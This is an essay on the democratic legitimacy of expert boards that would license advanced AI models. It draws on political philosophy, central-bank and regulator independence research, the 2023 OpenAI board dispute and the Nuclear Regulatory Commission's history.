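Private testing also raises a question of democratic authority. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the legitimacy of an AI governance system as "strained" when it delegates to non-democratic actors, and "failing" when private actors make the decisions without accountability to the people affected. Freedman answers that testers would only measure, as financial auditors do, while the government kept all the coercive power. That is convincing as long as officials can depart from the test result. If the law banned every model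 without a passing grade, the testers would in effect be issuing the licenses.

Even a tester with no legal power has to make value judgments. With a limited budget, it may have to choose between checking whether a model helps people make bioweapons and checking whether it manipulates children. It must also decide how much effort to put into each test, since a model that refuses a dangerous request for an hour may comply after a month of skilled attempts. Finally, it must set a pass mark. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous. A strict test might catch 9 of them and wrongly fail 18 safe ones, while a lenient test might catch 6 and wrongly fail 3. Science can't determine which test is better, because that depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to stop a safe one.

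Tucker accepts the general point. He thinks there is no neat boundary between politics and administration, and that only politics can settle where to draw one. Freedman's division can still work if Congress decides which harms to test for and which errors to tolerate. Testers should also publish their detailed results along with the grade, so people with other priorities can draw their own conclusions. Some results would have to stay secret because they would help attackers, and the public would depend on the testers' judgment for those.

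A government can also ignore the findings. A reader of Freedman's essay commented that the Commerce Department would not have waited for the testers to agree before it acted against Anthropic's models in June. The reader also pointed out that law and liability support the independence of financial auditors, whereas Freedman relies on reputation. Congress could borrow from the German merger rules and require officials to obtain an independent finding and publish their reasons if they depart from it. In an emergency, officials could act first and explain within a few weeks.

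Public exposure is a limited punishment for officials who break the rules. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) relies on openness to keep an AI regulator to its mandate, but concedes that a company still benefiting from the arrangement has a reason to stay even after the regulator has publicly broken the rules. A company that benefits from a president's decision would likewise be unlikely to complain that the president had ignored the evidence.

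An accurate report wouldn't by itself stop the incumbent who gains 10 from releasing a risky model. The incumbent can know that the expected loss is 30 and still benefit from the release, because the incumbent bears only a quarter of that loss. The report would help if it made voters more likely to blame the incumbent later. If the incumbent's share of the loss rose to two fifths, the incumbent would expect to lose 12, which is more than the gain of 10. A secret report, or one that voters couldn't follow, wouldn't change that share.

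## Expert judgment and the right to decide

If experts can measure the risks of an AI system better than politicians can, it is natural to ask why they shouldn't also decide whether to release it. Epistocracy means rule by those who know more, with political power allotted by competence. The argument for applying it to the most capable AI systems goes as follows:

1. Some decisions about these systems are better than others.
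2. Some people know more than everyone else about which decisions are better.
3. Those people should therefore decide.

The first two claims are hard to deny outright. Approving a model that helps criminals shut down a power grid is worse than fixing the model first, and someone who has tested models for years is more likely than a random voter to foresee the danger. Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether knowing better gives someone the right to decide for others.

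The philosopher Jason Brennan makes the best-known modern case for limiting the vote to competent citizens in his book *Against Democracy* (2016), which builds on his article *The Right to a Competent Electorate*. He imagines one jury that convicts after ignoring the trial, another that relies on a conspiracy theory, and a third that convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. He argues that none of them has any authority over the defendant, even if the verdict is correct. He concludes that it is unjust to take people's lives, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through a decision made incompetently or by incompetent or morally unreasonable people. He calls this the "competence principle". Elections also impose serious decisions on people who can't refuse them, so Brennan would give the vote only to citizens who show some competence, perhaps by passing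 an exam.

Supporters of an insulated AGI board can't use this argument as it stands. Brennan applies the principle to every decision, so five eminent scientists who approved a model after skimming the test results would violate it, just as a careless electorate would. Someone outside the board would have to find out how it had decided, so the principle supports hearings and judicial review as well as expertise. Moraro (2018), in *Against Epistocracy*, objects that Brennan mistakes competence for trustworthiness. A board member may understand a model perfectly and still approve it in the hope of a job with the company that built it.

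### From knowing better to ruling

David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, is willing to grant that political questions have better answers and that some people know more of them, but he denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). If being right were enough, Catholics could govern everyone else as long as Catholicism was true, and if they were powerful enough, they would need to convince only themselves that it was.

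Estlund holds that political authority needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. Qualified views can include mistaken ones but not crazy or vicious ones, and he leaves the exact boundary open. In *Why Not Epistocracy*, he tests this condition on John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He accepts that a better-educated population would govern itself more wisely, but argues that a reasonable person could still suspect that those who are educated share some prejudice that cancels out the benefit. Ingham and Wiens generalize this worry in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, arguing that selecting people for observed competence will often produce a biased group.

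Suspicion of expert judgment is reasonable in the case of AI. Many of the people who know the most about advanced models work for the companies that build them, or entered the field because they expected it to do good. A voter can accept that they understand the models better than anyone and still distrust their judgment about whether to slow AI development. Other voters may feel the same about safety researchers who entered the field because they were afraid of AI.

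Brennan accepts Estlund's condition but replies that he never said experts should be bosses, only that incompetent people shouldn't be. He also argues that a restricted electorate, even if it fails the condition, is less unjust than letting incompetent people rule. This reply does little to justify a board, even if it works for elections. An exam could exclude ignorant voters and still leave millions of people voting. A five-member board excludes almost everyone, including thousands of researchers as competent as its members, so its supporters have to explain why these five people in particular may decide.

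They can give a better answer by appealing to delegation. Voters then need to accept only that Congress lawfully appointed the members and can reverse that decision, not that the members are the wisest people available. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue more generally that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a kind of rule by the competent, in a way that avoids Estlund's objections.

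In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that Estlund has ruled out every form of epistocracy, but gives a practical reason for caution. The options available may depend on who is choosing. Suppose companies would obey a freeze that Congress had voted for but would spend years fighting the same order from a board. Congress might then get better results from an imperfect plan than the board could from its best one.

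### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The political scientist Robert Dahl used the term guardianship for rule by a small group with technical knowledge, moral understanding and the will to pursue the common good. His book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* examines what may be the most favorable case for such rule, since few subjects are as complex as nuclear weapons and none had consequences for so many people. But Dahl (1985) points out in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from the book, that the central questions are moral. An engineer who knows how far a missile can fly has no special insight into whether a country should destroy enemy cities after losing its own, or when it would be better to surrender.

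Dahl also thinks experts' technical judgment is less reliable than it looks. American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, arms control became harder, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to single warheads. As late as 1982, the warning center for a nuclear attack on North America had no reliable emergency power supply. Dahl also cites a review of studies from many fields by J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, who found that expertise had almost no benefit in making predictions. This evidence doesn't show that voters would have made fewer serious mistakes than the experts did.

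His argument that experts have no special answer to how much certainty is worth is stronger. Suppose a new flu is expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first program. When the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the same options by the number who would die, most people chose the second, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

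The philosopher Richard Rudner had made a related argument about science in 1953. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs much stronger evidence that a drug isn't toxic than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. The philosopher Heather Douglas later argued that scientists also make such choices earlier in the research, for example when pathologists decide whether an ambiguous slide of a rat's liver shows a tumor. AI testers face the same kind of choice when a model completes most of a cyberattack and then gets stuck.

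Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner that scientists can report a probability and let other people decide what to do about it. Freedman's plan to separate measurement from decisions relies on the same idea. But a board with power to approve models must also decide what to do. Suppose two members agree that a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. One thinks the catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as losing the model's benefits, and so would accept any risk below about 1 in 100. The other thinks it would be 10,000 times as bad, and so would accept only risks below about 1 in 10,000. The first votes for the release and the second votes against it, and no further test of the model could settle their disagreement.

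Dahl distinguishes delegated authority, which people can take back, from guardianship, which they can end only by revolution. An AGI board that Congress could abolish would exercise delegated authority, so Dahl's argument against guardianship doesn't rule it out. The argument does count against letting the board choose how much risk the country accepts.

### Equal say and blind deference

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano objects to epistocracy on grounds of equality. People disagree about justice, and their own interests bias their views of it. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) argues that a society must therefore treat its members as equals in a way that all of them can see, and that it does so by giving each person an equal say. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016), Brennan answers that people can have equal moral rights even if some of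 them have worse judgment, and that saying so isn't unjust. This seems right as far as it goes, since telling people that a surgeon knows more about surgery doesn't wrong them. But citizens can't refuse a national decision about AGI the way a patient can refuse an operation.

Christiano thinks an equal say is especially appropriate where people have roughly equal stakes. Stakes are close to equal in a decision that could lead to a catastrophe, because almost everyone's basic interests depend on it. He also accepts that courts may strike down laws that clearly violate core democratic or liberal rights if they do this reliably, though he thinks something is lost when a court has to step in. By the same reasoning, an unelected board might legitimately stop a government from using AI to keep its opponents from voting.

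Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern, asks when people can follow experts without giving up self-government. In *A militant defence of democracy*, Lafont (2020) accepts that people may defer to experts even if they know nothing about the technical details. She objects to what she calls politically blind deference, in which people have no reason to expect the decision-maker to choose what they would choose if they had the relevant information. A voter may have excellent reasons to think a board's decisions will be correct and still defer blindly in this sense, because a correct decision may not fit the voter's own interests and values.

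The political theorist Jane Mansbridge seems to think that deference isn't blind if citizens authorized the decision-maker and can revoke that authority. Lafont, in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, answers that people who authorize a dictator don't live in a democracy just because they can change their minds later. The comparison to a dictator is unfair to an AGI board with narrow powers, though it would be reasonable for one that could shape the whole economy. Lafont accepts that unelected experts may set interest rates if the public has first settled the goals. An AGI board that only applied a risk limit set by Congress could meet the same condition.

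### Are many heads better than five?

The political theorist Hélène Landemore questions whether a few experts would make better decisions. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), she argues that a group's intelligence depends more on how differently its members think than on how able each member is. Nurses, electricians and teachers, for example, may foresee failures that five computer scientists would not.

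The simplest mathematical support for decisions by large groups is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out its conditions. A group chooses between two options by majority vote, one option is correct, and each member judges independently and is right more than half the time. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows.

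A large group of voters can be more reliable than a small board, even if each voter is right less often than each board member. Suppose a board has five members who are each right 70 percent of the time. The chance that a majority of them are right is 10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵, or about 84 percent. If 1,001 voters are each right only 55 percent of the time, the same calculation gives their majority a 99.9 percent chance of being right.

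These results depend on people making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that in one case out of five, everyone relies on the same misleading safety report and gets the answer wrong. To keep each person's overall accuracy the same, assume that board members are right 87.5 percent of the time in the other cases, and voters 68.75 percent. The public's advantage almost disappears, and even a million voters couldn't be right more than 80 percent of the time.

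| | Majority of a board of five is right | Majority of 1,001 voters is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors; members right 70% of the time, voters 55% | 84% | 99.9% |
| Same individual accuracy, but one case in five misleads everyone | 79% | 80% |
| Independent errors; everyone right 45% of the time | 41% | Less than 0.1% |

In the last row, a bias, perhaps from a successful advertising campaign, makes everyone slightly more likely to be wrong than right, and the large group is then almost certain to be wrong. The theorem therefore can't show that voters should decide about AGI unless there is separate evidence that they are usually right about it. The theorem also gives the board little support, since five people who trained in the same laboratories and read the same report may judge little better than one person.

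Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that competence and independence are in tension. For example, shared evidence can make everyone better informed but also expose everyone to the same mistake. They reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible but defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable. An AGI board could act on the modest claim by commissioning separate tests from teams that don't see one another's results.

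Besides Condorcet, Landemore's argument rests heavily on studies by Lu Hong and Scott Page, as *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) notes. In these computer experiments, varied teams of problem-solvers outperformed teams of the ablest individuals. But every simulated problem-solver was looking for the same thing, unlike people who disagree about whether a faster cure for cancer is worth a small risk of disaster.

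The argument from diversity may also fail to justify universal voting. Lafont points out that a representative sample would be enough to capture the variety of views, so no one else would need to vote. Estlund notes that a few wise rulers could listen to a wide public discussion and then vote alone. The case for giving everyone a vote has to rest on Christiano's point about equality or Lafont's about coercion, because neither depends on voters being clever.

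### What experts and the public think about AI

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and, separately, more than 1,000 AI experts. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Fifteen percent of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51 percent of the public. Both groups worried that government regulation would be too lax.

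The survey predates the models and disputes of 2026, so opinions may have changed. It also can't show which group is right. The experts may be more hopeful because they understand the technology, or because three quarters of them expected to benefit from it personally. A board that shared their outlook would probably approve models that most voters would want to stop. That might be good policy, but it would probably fail Lafont's test, because voters would have little reason to expect the board to choose as they would.

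Experts also disagree. In a Pew survey, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues found that male experts were more optimistic about AI than female experts. Two equally qualified boards could therefore reach different decisions because one had more women on it, which is the kind of effect Estlund has in mind.

Experts disagree even more about AGI. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer to the main question was 5 percent. Wording mattered even more for timing. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. The two milestones are so similar that knowledge can hardly explain a gap of 69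 years. The forecasts have surely changed since then, as AI has advanced quickly, but the survey shows how unstable expert opinion on AGI can be.

Some decisions about AGI can be better than others even though experts disagree. A model that will help attackers disable hospitals will do so whatever the experts think. The disagreement casts more doubt on the claim that some people know better. Some researchers probably have better judgment about catastrophic risk than others, but nobody can yet identify them from a record of correct predictions about AGI. The claim is much stronger for narrow questions, such as whether a model can break into a particular kind of computer, because other experts can repeat the test.

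Where experts disagree, whoever appoints the board has a large influence on what it decides. Suppose three fifths of the qualified experts would approve a model and two fifths would refuse it. A board of five drawn at random from a large pool would approve it about 68 percent of the time, and a president who knew the candidates' views could make the result almost certain. *Against Epistocracy* (a critique of Brennan's book, not Moraro's article of the same title) adds that people who know more about politics also tend to be more dogmatic. Knowledgeable appointees may therefore not change their minds when the evidence changes.

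### Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. It is one way to learn what the public might think about AI after studying it. In November 2025, a research center at the Swiss university EPFL held one with the University of Geneva for French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that its 40 members produced 20 proposals and the organizers surveyed 734 residents. According to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, people used AI heavily despite serious worries about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy.

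An Irish patients' organization convened a jury of 24 people between September and December 2024 to consider AI in healthcare. The jury called for strong legislation and regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Belgium held a panel on AI during its 2024 presidency of the European Union. According to Missions Publiques, the organizers drew the panel's members by lot, brought them together for three weekends and measured their attitudes toward AI and democracy before and after.

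These assemblies show that people without technical training can work through questions about AI and agree on recommendations. They provide much less evidence about AGI, since the Irish jury dealt only with healthcare and none of the three had to decide whether to release a dangerous model. They were also small, and even a random sample of 40 people would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points on an evenly split vote. The choice of speakers could also influence the results.

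Lafont welcomes assemblies that advise but opposes giving them binding power, because members often change their minds drastically during the discussions and people who didn't take part have no particular reason to expect the result to match their own views. Her argument is weaker when an assembly is nearly unanimous. If 36 of 40 randomly chosen people reached the same conclusion after hearing the evidence, other citizens would have some reason to think they would have reached it too, and Lafont's test is what people would choose if they were informed. An assembly could reasonably recommend a risk limit for AGI to Congress, but a single group of 40 shouldn't set one.

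Interest in citizens' assemblies on AI is growing. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national assembly, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* makes a similar recommendation to the Scottish and British governments.

### When the evidence is secret

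An assembly can't weigh evidence it isn't allowed to see, and some of the most important evidence about AGI will be secret. Dahl recognized this problem in a 1953 essay, quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), where he called it scarcely debatable that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy".

Officials who have read a classified report know things that nobody else does because someone gave them access, and Congress could give outside scientists the same access. Secrecy therefore strengthens the case for expert rule less than it seems to. It also leaves fewer people able to catch a mistake in the report.

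Van Buuren argues in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that nuclear weapons limit democracy partly because of what they are and partly because of what governments assume nuclear strategy requires. She concludes that no nuclear strategy makes these weapons sufficiently compatible with democracy. AI may leave more room for openness, because a government that has to hide instructions for an attack can often still publish what kind of harm a board feared and how much risk it was willing to accept.

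Presidential control wouldn't solve the problem of secrecy either. Van Buuren points out in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* that every president since 1945 has had sole legal authority to start a nuclear war. Yet Dahl quotes the official who looked after the briefcase of launch codes from the Johnson to the Carter administration, who wrote that no president he knew of had kept up with its contents. A president with full legal power over AGI might understand the secret evidence no better than voters do, and depend on the same few experts as the board.

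## Independence in law and independence in practice

Political scientists distinguish *de jure* independence, which is written in law, from *de facto* independence, which is exercised in practice. A president might follow an AGI board's advice on almost everything despite having full legal power over it, or the board might do what the White House wanted even though no president could dismiss it. Whether the board would escape elected control depends on its *de facto* independence, and researchers have spent more than thirty years measuring how closely that matches independence in law.

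### Scoring the law

Economists began by measuring the independence of central banks. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored 16 provisions of the central-bank laws of 72 countries from 0 to 1, using laws from four decades. For example, a bank gets 0 on dismissal if the executive can fire the governor unconditionally, and 0.83 if it can do so only for reasons unrelated to policy. Rules about the governor count for 20 percent of the total score, the bank's say over policy and its legal objectives for 15 percent each, and limits on its lending to the government for 50 percent. In the 1980s West Germany scored highest, at 0.69, and Poland lowest, at 0.10. The United States scored 0.48.

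Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, adapted an earlier measure of legal independence to 33 regulators in seven European countries. His index has 21 questions in five groups: the agency's head, its board, its relations with the government and parliament, its finances and organization, and its powers. Each group counts for a fifth of the total, although the last has only one question. Scores ranged from 0, where a ministry regulated the sector itself, to 0.75 for the Belgian and Italian energy regulators.

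Such weights are partly guesswork. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, the political scientists Hanretty and Koop also object that earlier indexes confuse independence with power, since an agency can use a few powers freely or many powers under orders. They surveyed regulators around the world and analyzed 175 of them with a method that examiners use to identify test questions that separate strong students from weak ones. A provision gets more weight if agencies that have it also tend to be independent in other ways. Four of Gilardi's questions failed this test and were dropped, including who appoints the agency's head and whether the agency shares its powers.

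The political scientist Jennifer Selin applied a similar method to 321 US federal agencies in *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2015), using more than 50 legal features. She found two dimensions of independence. One is how far the law limits politicians' choice of an agency's leaders, for example through fixed terms or party balance. The other is how far it limits their power to review the agency's decisions, for example by letting the agency send Congress a budget without White House approval. An agency can score high on one and low on the other. Removal protection belongs to the first dimension, so an agency that loses it formally keeps any limits on political review of its decisions.

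### An AGI board's score

Suppose Congress creates a five-member licensing board whose members can serve two five-year terms. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and they may not hold other government posts. Congress controls the budget, and the Commerce Department keeps its export controls, so the board shares regulatory authority with the executive branch. The table shows this board's scores on Gilardi's index with and without for-cause removal protection.

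| Group (one fifth each) | Scores on each question | With protection | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Term 0.60; appointment 0.75; dismissal 0.67 or 0; no other posts 1; one reappointment 0.50; no legal requirement that appointees be independent 0 | 0.587 | 0.475 |
| Other members | The same | 0.587 | 0.475 |
| President and Congress | Law declares the board independent 1; annual reports for information only 0.67 and 0.67; only courts can overturn decisions 1 | 0.835 | 0.835 |
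| Money and organization | Government funding 0; government control of the budget 0; board organizes itself 1; shared control of staffing 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Powers | Shared with the government 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| **Total** | | **0.527** | **0.482** |

Losing removal protection lowers the board's independence score by less than 0.05, about the difference between the Dutch securities regulator and the German telecommunications regulator in Gilardi's 2002 data. Giving the board sole authority over AI models would raise its score by 0.15, more than three times as much, even if the president could fire every member. The equivalent loss of protection would lower a central bank's score on Cukierman's index by about 0.04.

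These averages probably understate what the president gains, because they treat each safeguard as separate. A five-year term offers little protection if the president can end it at any time. Rescoring the terms as lasting at the president's discretion lowers the total to 0.46. If the president could also reverse any decision by threatening to fire people, the total would fall to 0.41. The same change in the law would then lower the total by 0.12, nearly three times the first figure.

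*Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop 2012) gives the rule on dismissing an agency's head a weight of 0.58, compared with 1.52 for the rule on holding other government posts. These weights measure how well each rule predicts the rest of the statute, so they don't show how much a president could do if the rule were removed.

### Whether practice follows the law

Argentina's central-bank governors had a legal term of four years, but by tradition they offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. Between 1950 and 1989 they lasted about one year on average. Cukierman and colleagues also counted how often each country changed its governor, and found almost no correlation between turnover and their index of legal independence. They suspect that a bank loses much of its independence once governors change more often than every four or five years, because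 governors then tend to leave before the politicians do. Slow turnover is harder to interpret, since an obedient governor may keep the job for decades.

Hanretty and Koop applied this approach to 321 chief executives of 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. To measure actual independence, they combined turnover with the share of new governments that got a new agency head within six months. The simple correlation between legal and actual independence was only 0.03. After they controlled for how firmly each country respected the rule of law and how many political actors could block a decision, an agency one standard deviation more independent in law was about a quarter of a standard deviation more independent in practice. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had about twice the effect.

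Their cases also show that politicians seldom need to fire anyone. Greece's new government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator in 2004, but governments more often wait for a term to end and choose someone else, as Portugal did with a competition chief who had pursued former state-owned utilities. For-cause protection would not have kept him in office, because his term had ended. An AGI board whose members served one long term, with no reappointment, would be safer from this pressure.

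Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, studied 16 Western European regulators. He measured their independence from politicians and from the regulated industry separately, using evidence such as how often people moved between jobs at the agency and jobs in politics or industry, how often the two sides met, and how much outsiders influenced the agency's decisions. He concluded that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, report that the agencies' scores for legal independence explained only 5 percent of the variation in their independence from politicians. Germany's financial regulator was more independent than its statute suggested, and the Dutch telecommunications regulator was less so. With only 16 agencies, though, the estimate is so imprecise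 that the true effect of the law could be zero or very large.

Older agencies tended to be more independent of politicians, though Hanretty and Koop found no such effect in their larger sample. Agencies that were active in European networks of regulators tended to be more independent of industry. Gilardi and Maggetti also think an agency's relationships with politicians and industry are connected, because "an agency cannot be a servant of two masters". If they are right, freeing an AGI board from the president could let AI companies influence it more.

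Politicians may also respond to legal independence by choosing different people. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, traced the party ties of about 700 senior appointees at more than 100 regulators in 16 countries. The share with ties to a governing party was 14 percent in the fifth of cases with the least legal independence and 35 percent in the fifth with the most. The pattern held after he allowed for differences between countries. It makes sense, because a minister who can't give orders has more reason to appoint someone who will do what the minister wants without them. A president who can remove board members at will might therefore be more willing to put a respected outsider on an AGI board, knowing that the choice is easy to undo, though the outsider would also know this.

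### Central banks and inflation

The best-known evidence for insulation is that countries with more independent central banks have had lower inflation. Cukierman and colleagues used D = π/(1 + π), where π is the inflation rate and D is the share of its value that money loses in a year, to keep a few countries with three-digit inflation from dominating the results. Among industrial countries, D was 0.06 lower for each 1-point increase in the legal independence score. At that rate, raising a country's score from 0.2 to 0.7 would lower D by 0.03, which would take inflation from 7 percent to just under 4.

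In developing countries, legal independence made no measurable difference to inflation, but turnover of central bank governors did. One extra change of governor per year was associated with a 0.28 increase in D. By that estimate, moving from a new governor every five years to a new one every year would raise inflation from 20 percent to about 64 percent.

Even in the industrial countries, the result came from the limits on central bank lending to the government, and the rules on appointing and dismissing governors explained nothing significant. By analogy, a law that forbids the release of any model that fails certain tests might do more for safety than a law that protects the people who decide on releases. The analogy is loose, because checking whether a bank has lent money is much easier than checking whether a test has caught every danger.

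The direction of causation is also unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* reports the objection that countries may create independent central banks because they already want stability, in which case the banks get credit for stability that voters' preferences produced. Japan in the 1980s suggests this is possible. Its central bank scored only 0.18 for independence, but inflation averaged 3 percent, and Cukierman and colleagues point to a finance ministry that was strongly opposed to inflation. They also found that high turnover of governors in one decade predicted inflation in the next, and that inflation predicted turnover. Inflation discredits a central bank, which makes its governor easier to replace, and a weaker governor then allows more inflation.

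Later research weakened the finding further. VoxEU's *Central bank independence and transparency* reports a new estimate, based on both the original data and a newer measure, of a weak or nonexistent relationship between independence and inflation across a wider set of countries. The inflation record is therefore only modest evidence in favor of an AGI board. A country worried enough about AI to create a strong board might have been careful without one.

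Independence doesn't guarantee competence, either. Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent in law and in practice, as Gilardi and Maggetti note, and it still failed to prevent the financial crisis that began in 2008. The government then decided to break it up.

### The OpenAI board in November 2023

Perhaps the closest thing yet to an insulated AGI board was a private one, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI and its commercial subsidiary in 2023. The directors chose their own successors, and investors could not vote them out. The company's rules put its mission, to make AGI benefit humanity, ahead of profit. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said publicly that the board's power to fire him was important.

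On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. Many of them stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

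OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman was reversed without anyone having to prove it unlawful. A law firm's review later found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The board had the legal power to fire him but needed the staff's cooperation to run the company afterwards. A fuller explanation might have kept some of the staff on the board's side, and in that way accountability would have strengthened the board.

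Companies would find it harder to defeat a licensing board this way, because a court can fine a company that releases a model without a license, however many of its employees object. But the board of a state AGI project would be about as vulnerable as OpenAI's, because it would depend on researchers who could resign and on suppliers of computing power who might side with them. When employees and investors overruled OpenAI's board, the public had no say and gained nothing. People who worry that an insulated board would escape democratic control should also ask who would take over if its legal powers failed.

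### Independence without legal protection

Some American agencies have been fairly independent without removal protection. MacCarthy points out that presidents have long been able to fire the head of the Food and Drug Administration at will, yet they have usually left decisions about individual drugs to its specialists. The Federal Communications Commission's statute has no explicit for-cause clause, but earlier presidents assumed that its members' fixed terms protected them. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter* need not end independence everywhere, because custom can protect officials when the law doesn't, as long as presidents expect consequences for breaking it.

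An AGI board would start without such customs. Presidents would also have stronger reasons to interfere with its decisions than with those about most drugs, and MacCarthy concedes that the current administration may not respect the old restraints. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) says that a regulator's ability to act independently depends heavily on how it attracts, keeps and motivates its staff. An AGI board would find this difficult because it would compete with AI companies for the same people.

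A loss of independence may be hard to see. Branch expects *Slaughter* to change the Federal Trade Commission gradually, through its enforcement priorities and readings of the law, with few open orders from the White House. Turnover figures would not show this, because a commissioner who gives in keeps the job. A more informative measure would be how often members of an AGI board voted against a president's known wishes and stayed in office.

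Supporters of insulation therefore can't rely on a for-cause removal clause, even if the courts someday allow one again. Opponents also can't assume that at-will removal gives voters control, because a board with a strong reputation and loyal staff could become very hard for a president to overrule, even if the president could fire any member at will. Voters would then have lost some control over AGI without Congress having voted to take it away.

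## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent

People who want a licensing body for AI often point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has licensed American civilian reactors since 1975. Its record provides fifty years of evidence about how an insulated safety regulator behaves, and its recent history shows how quickly a president can change such an agency.

### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

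In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made the country's nuclear weapons, both to encourage the new industry and to keep it safe. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, calls these duties "inseparable and incompatible" in many respects. AEC commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" might stop the technology from developing.

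The conflict became public in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor, Fermi 1, within thirty miles of Detroit. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. The AEC withheld the report from Congress's atomic energy committee and from Michigan's governor, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), and its chairman attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review. The AEC then issued a conditional permit. Years later, two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies melted, though no radiation escaped.

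The AEC tried to solve the problem internally. It gave regulation its own director in 1961 and moved the regulators to a separate site in 1963, but distrust kept growing. In 1971 it rushed out rules on emergency cooling after disappointing tests. The hearings on those rules lasted 135 days and exposed disagreements among its own experts. Also in 1971, a federal court ruled that the AEC's reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act".

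Utilities were also unhappy, because the average wait for a construction permit had risen from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. After the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon asked Congress for an agency that would license plants faster. Supporters and critics of nuclear power therefore both wanted to separate promotion from regulation, as the NRC's *Our History* notes. In October 1974 Congress gave the development work to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and responsibility for safety to the NRC.

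The NRC has five members with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. The statute let the president remove members only for cause, but the president chooses the chair from among them, and presidents have used that power to redirect the agency. Geiger (2026) recounts in *The transformation of the NRC* that Jimmy Carter replaced the chairman, Joseph Hendrie, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Ronald Reagan reinstated Hendrie in 1981, apparently because licensing had been slow. Both times the displaced chairman stayed on as a commissioner.

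### Too close to the industry, or too hard on it

At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open, the operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped. According to the NRC's own history, similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. Congress had changed the agency's mission, but many of the same people still worked there, and a commission that President Carter appointed under John Kemeny found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" in key NRC offices.

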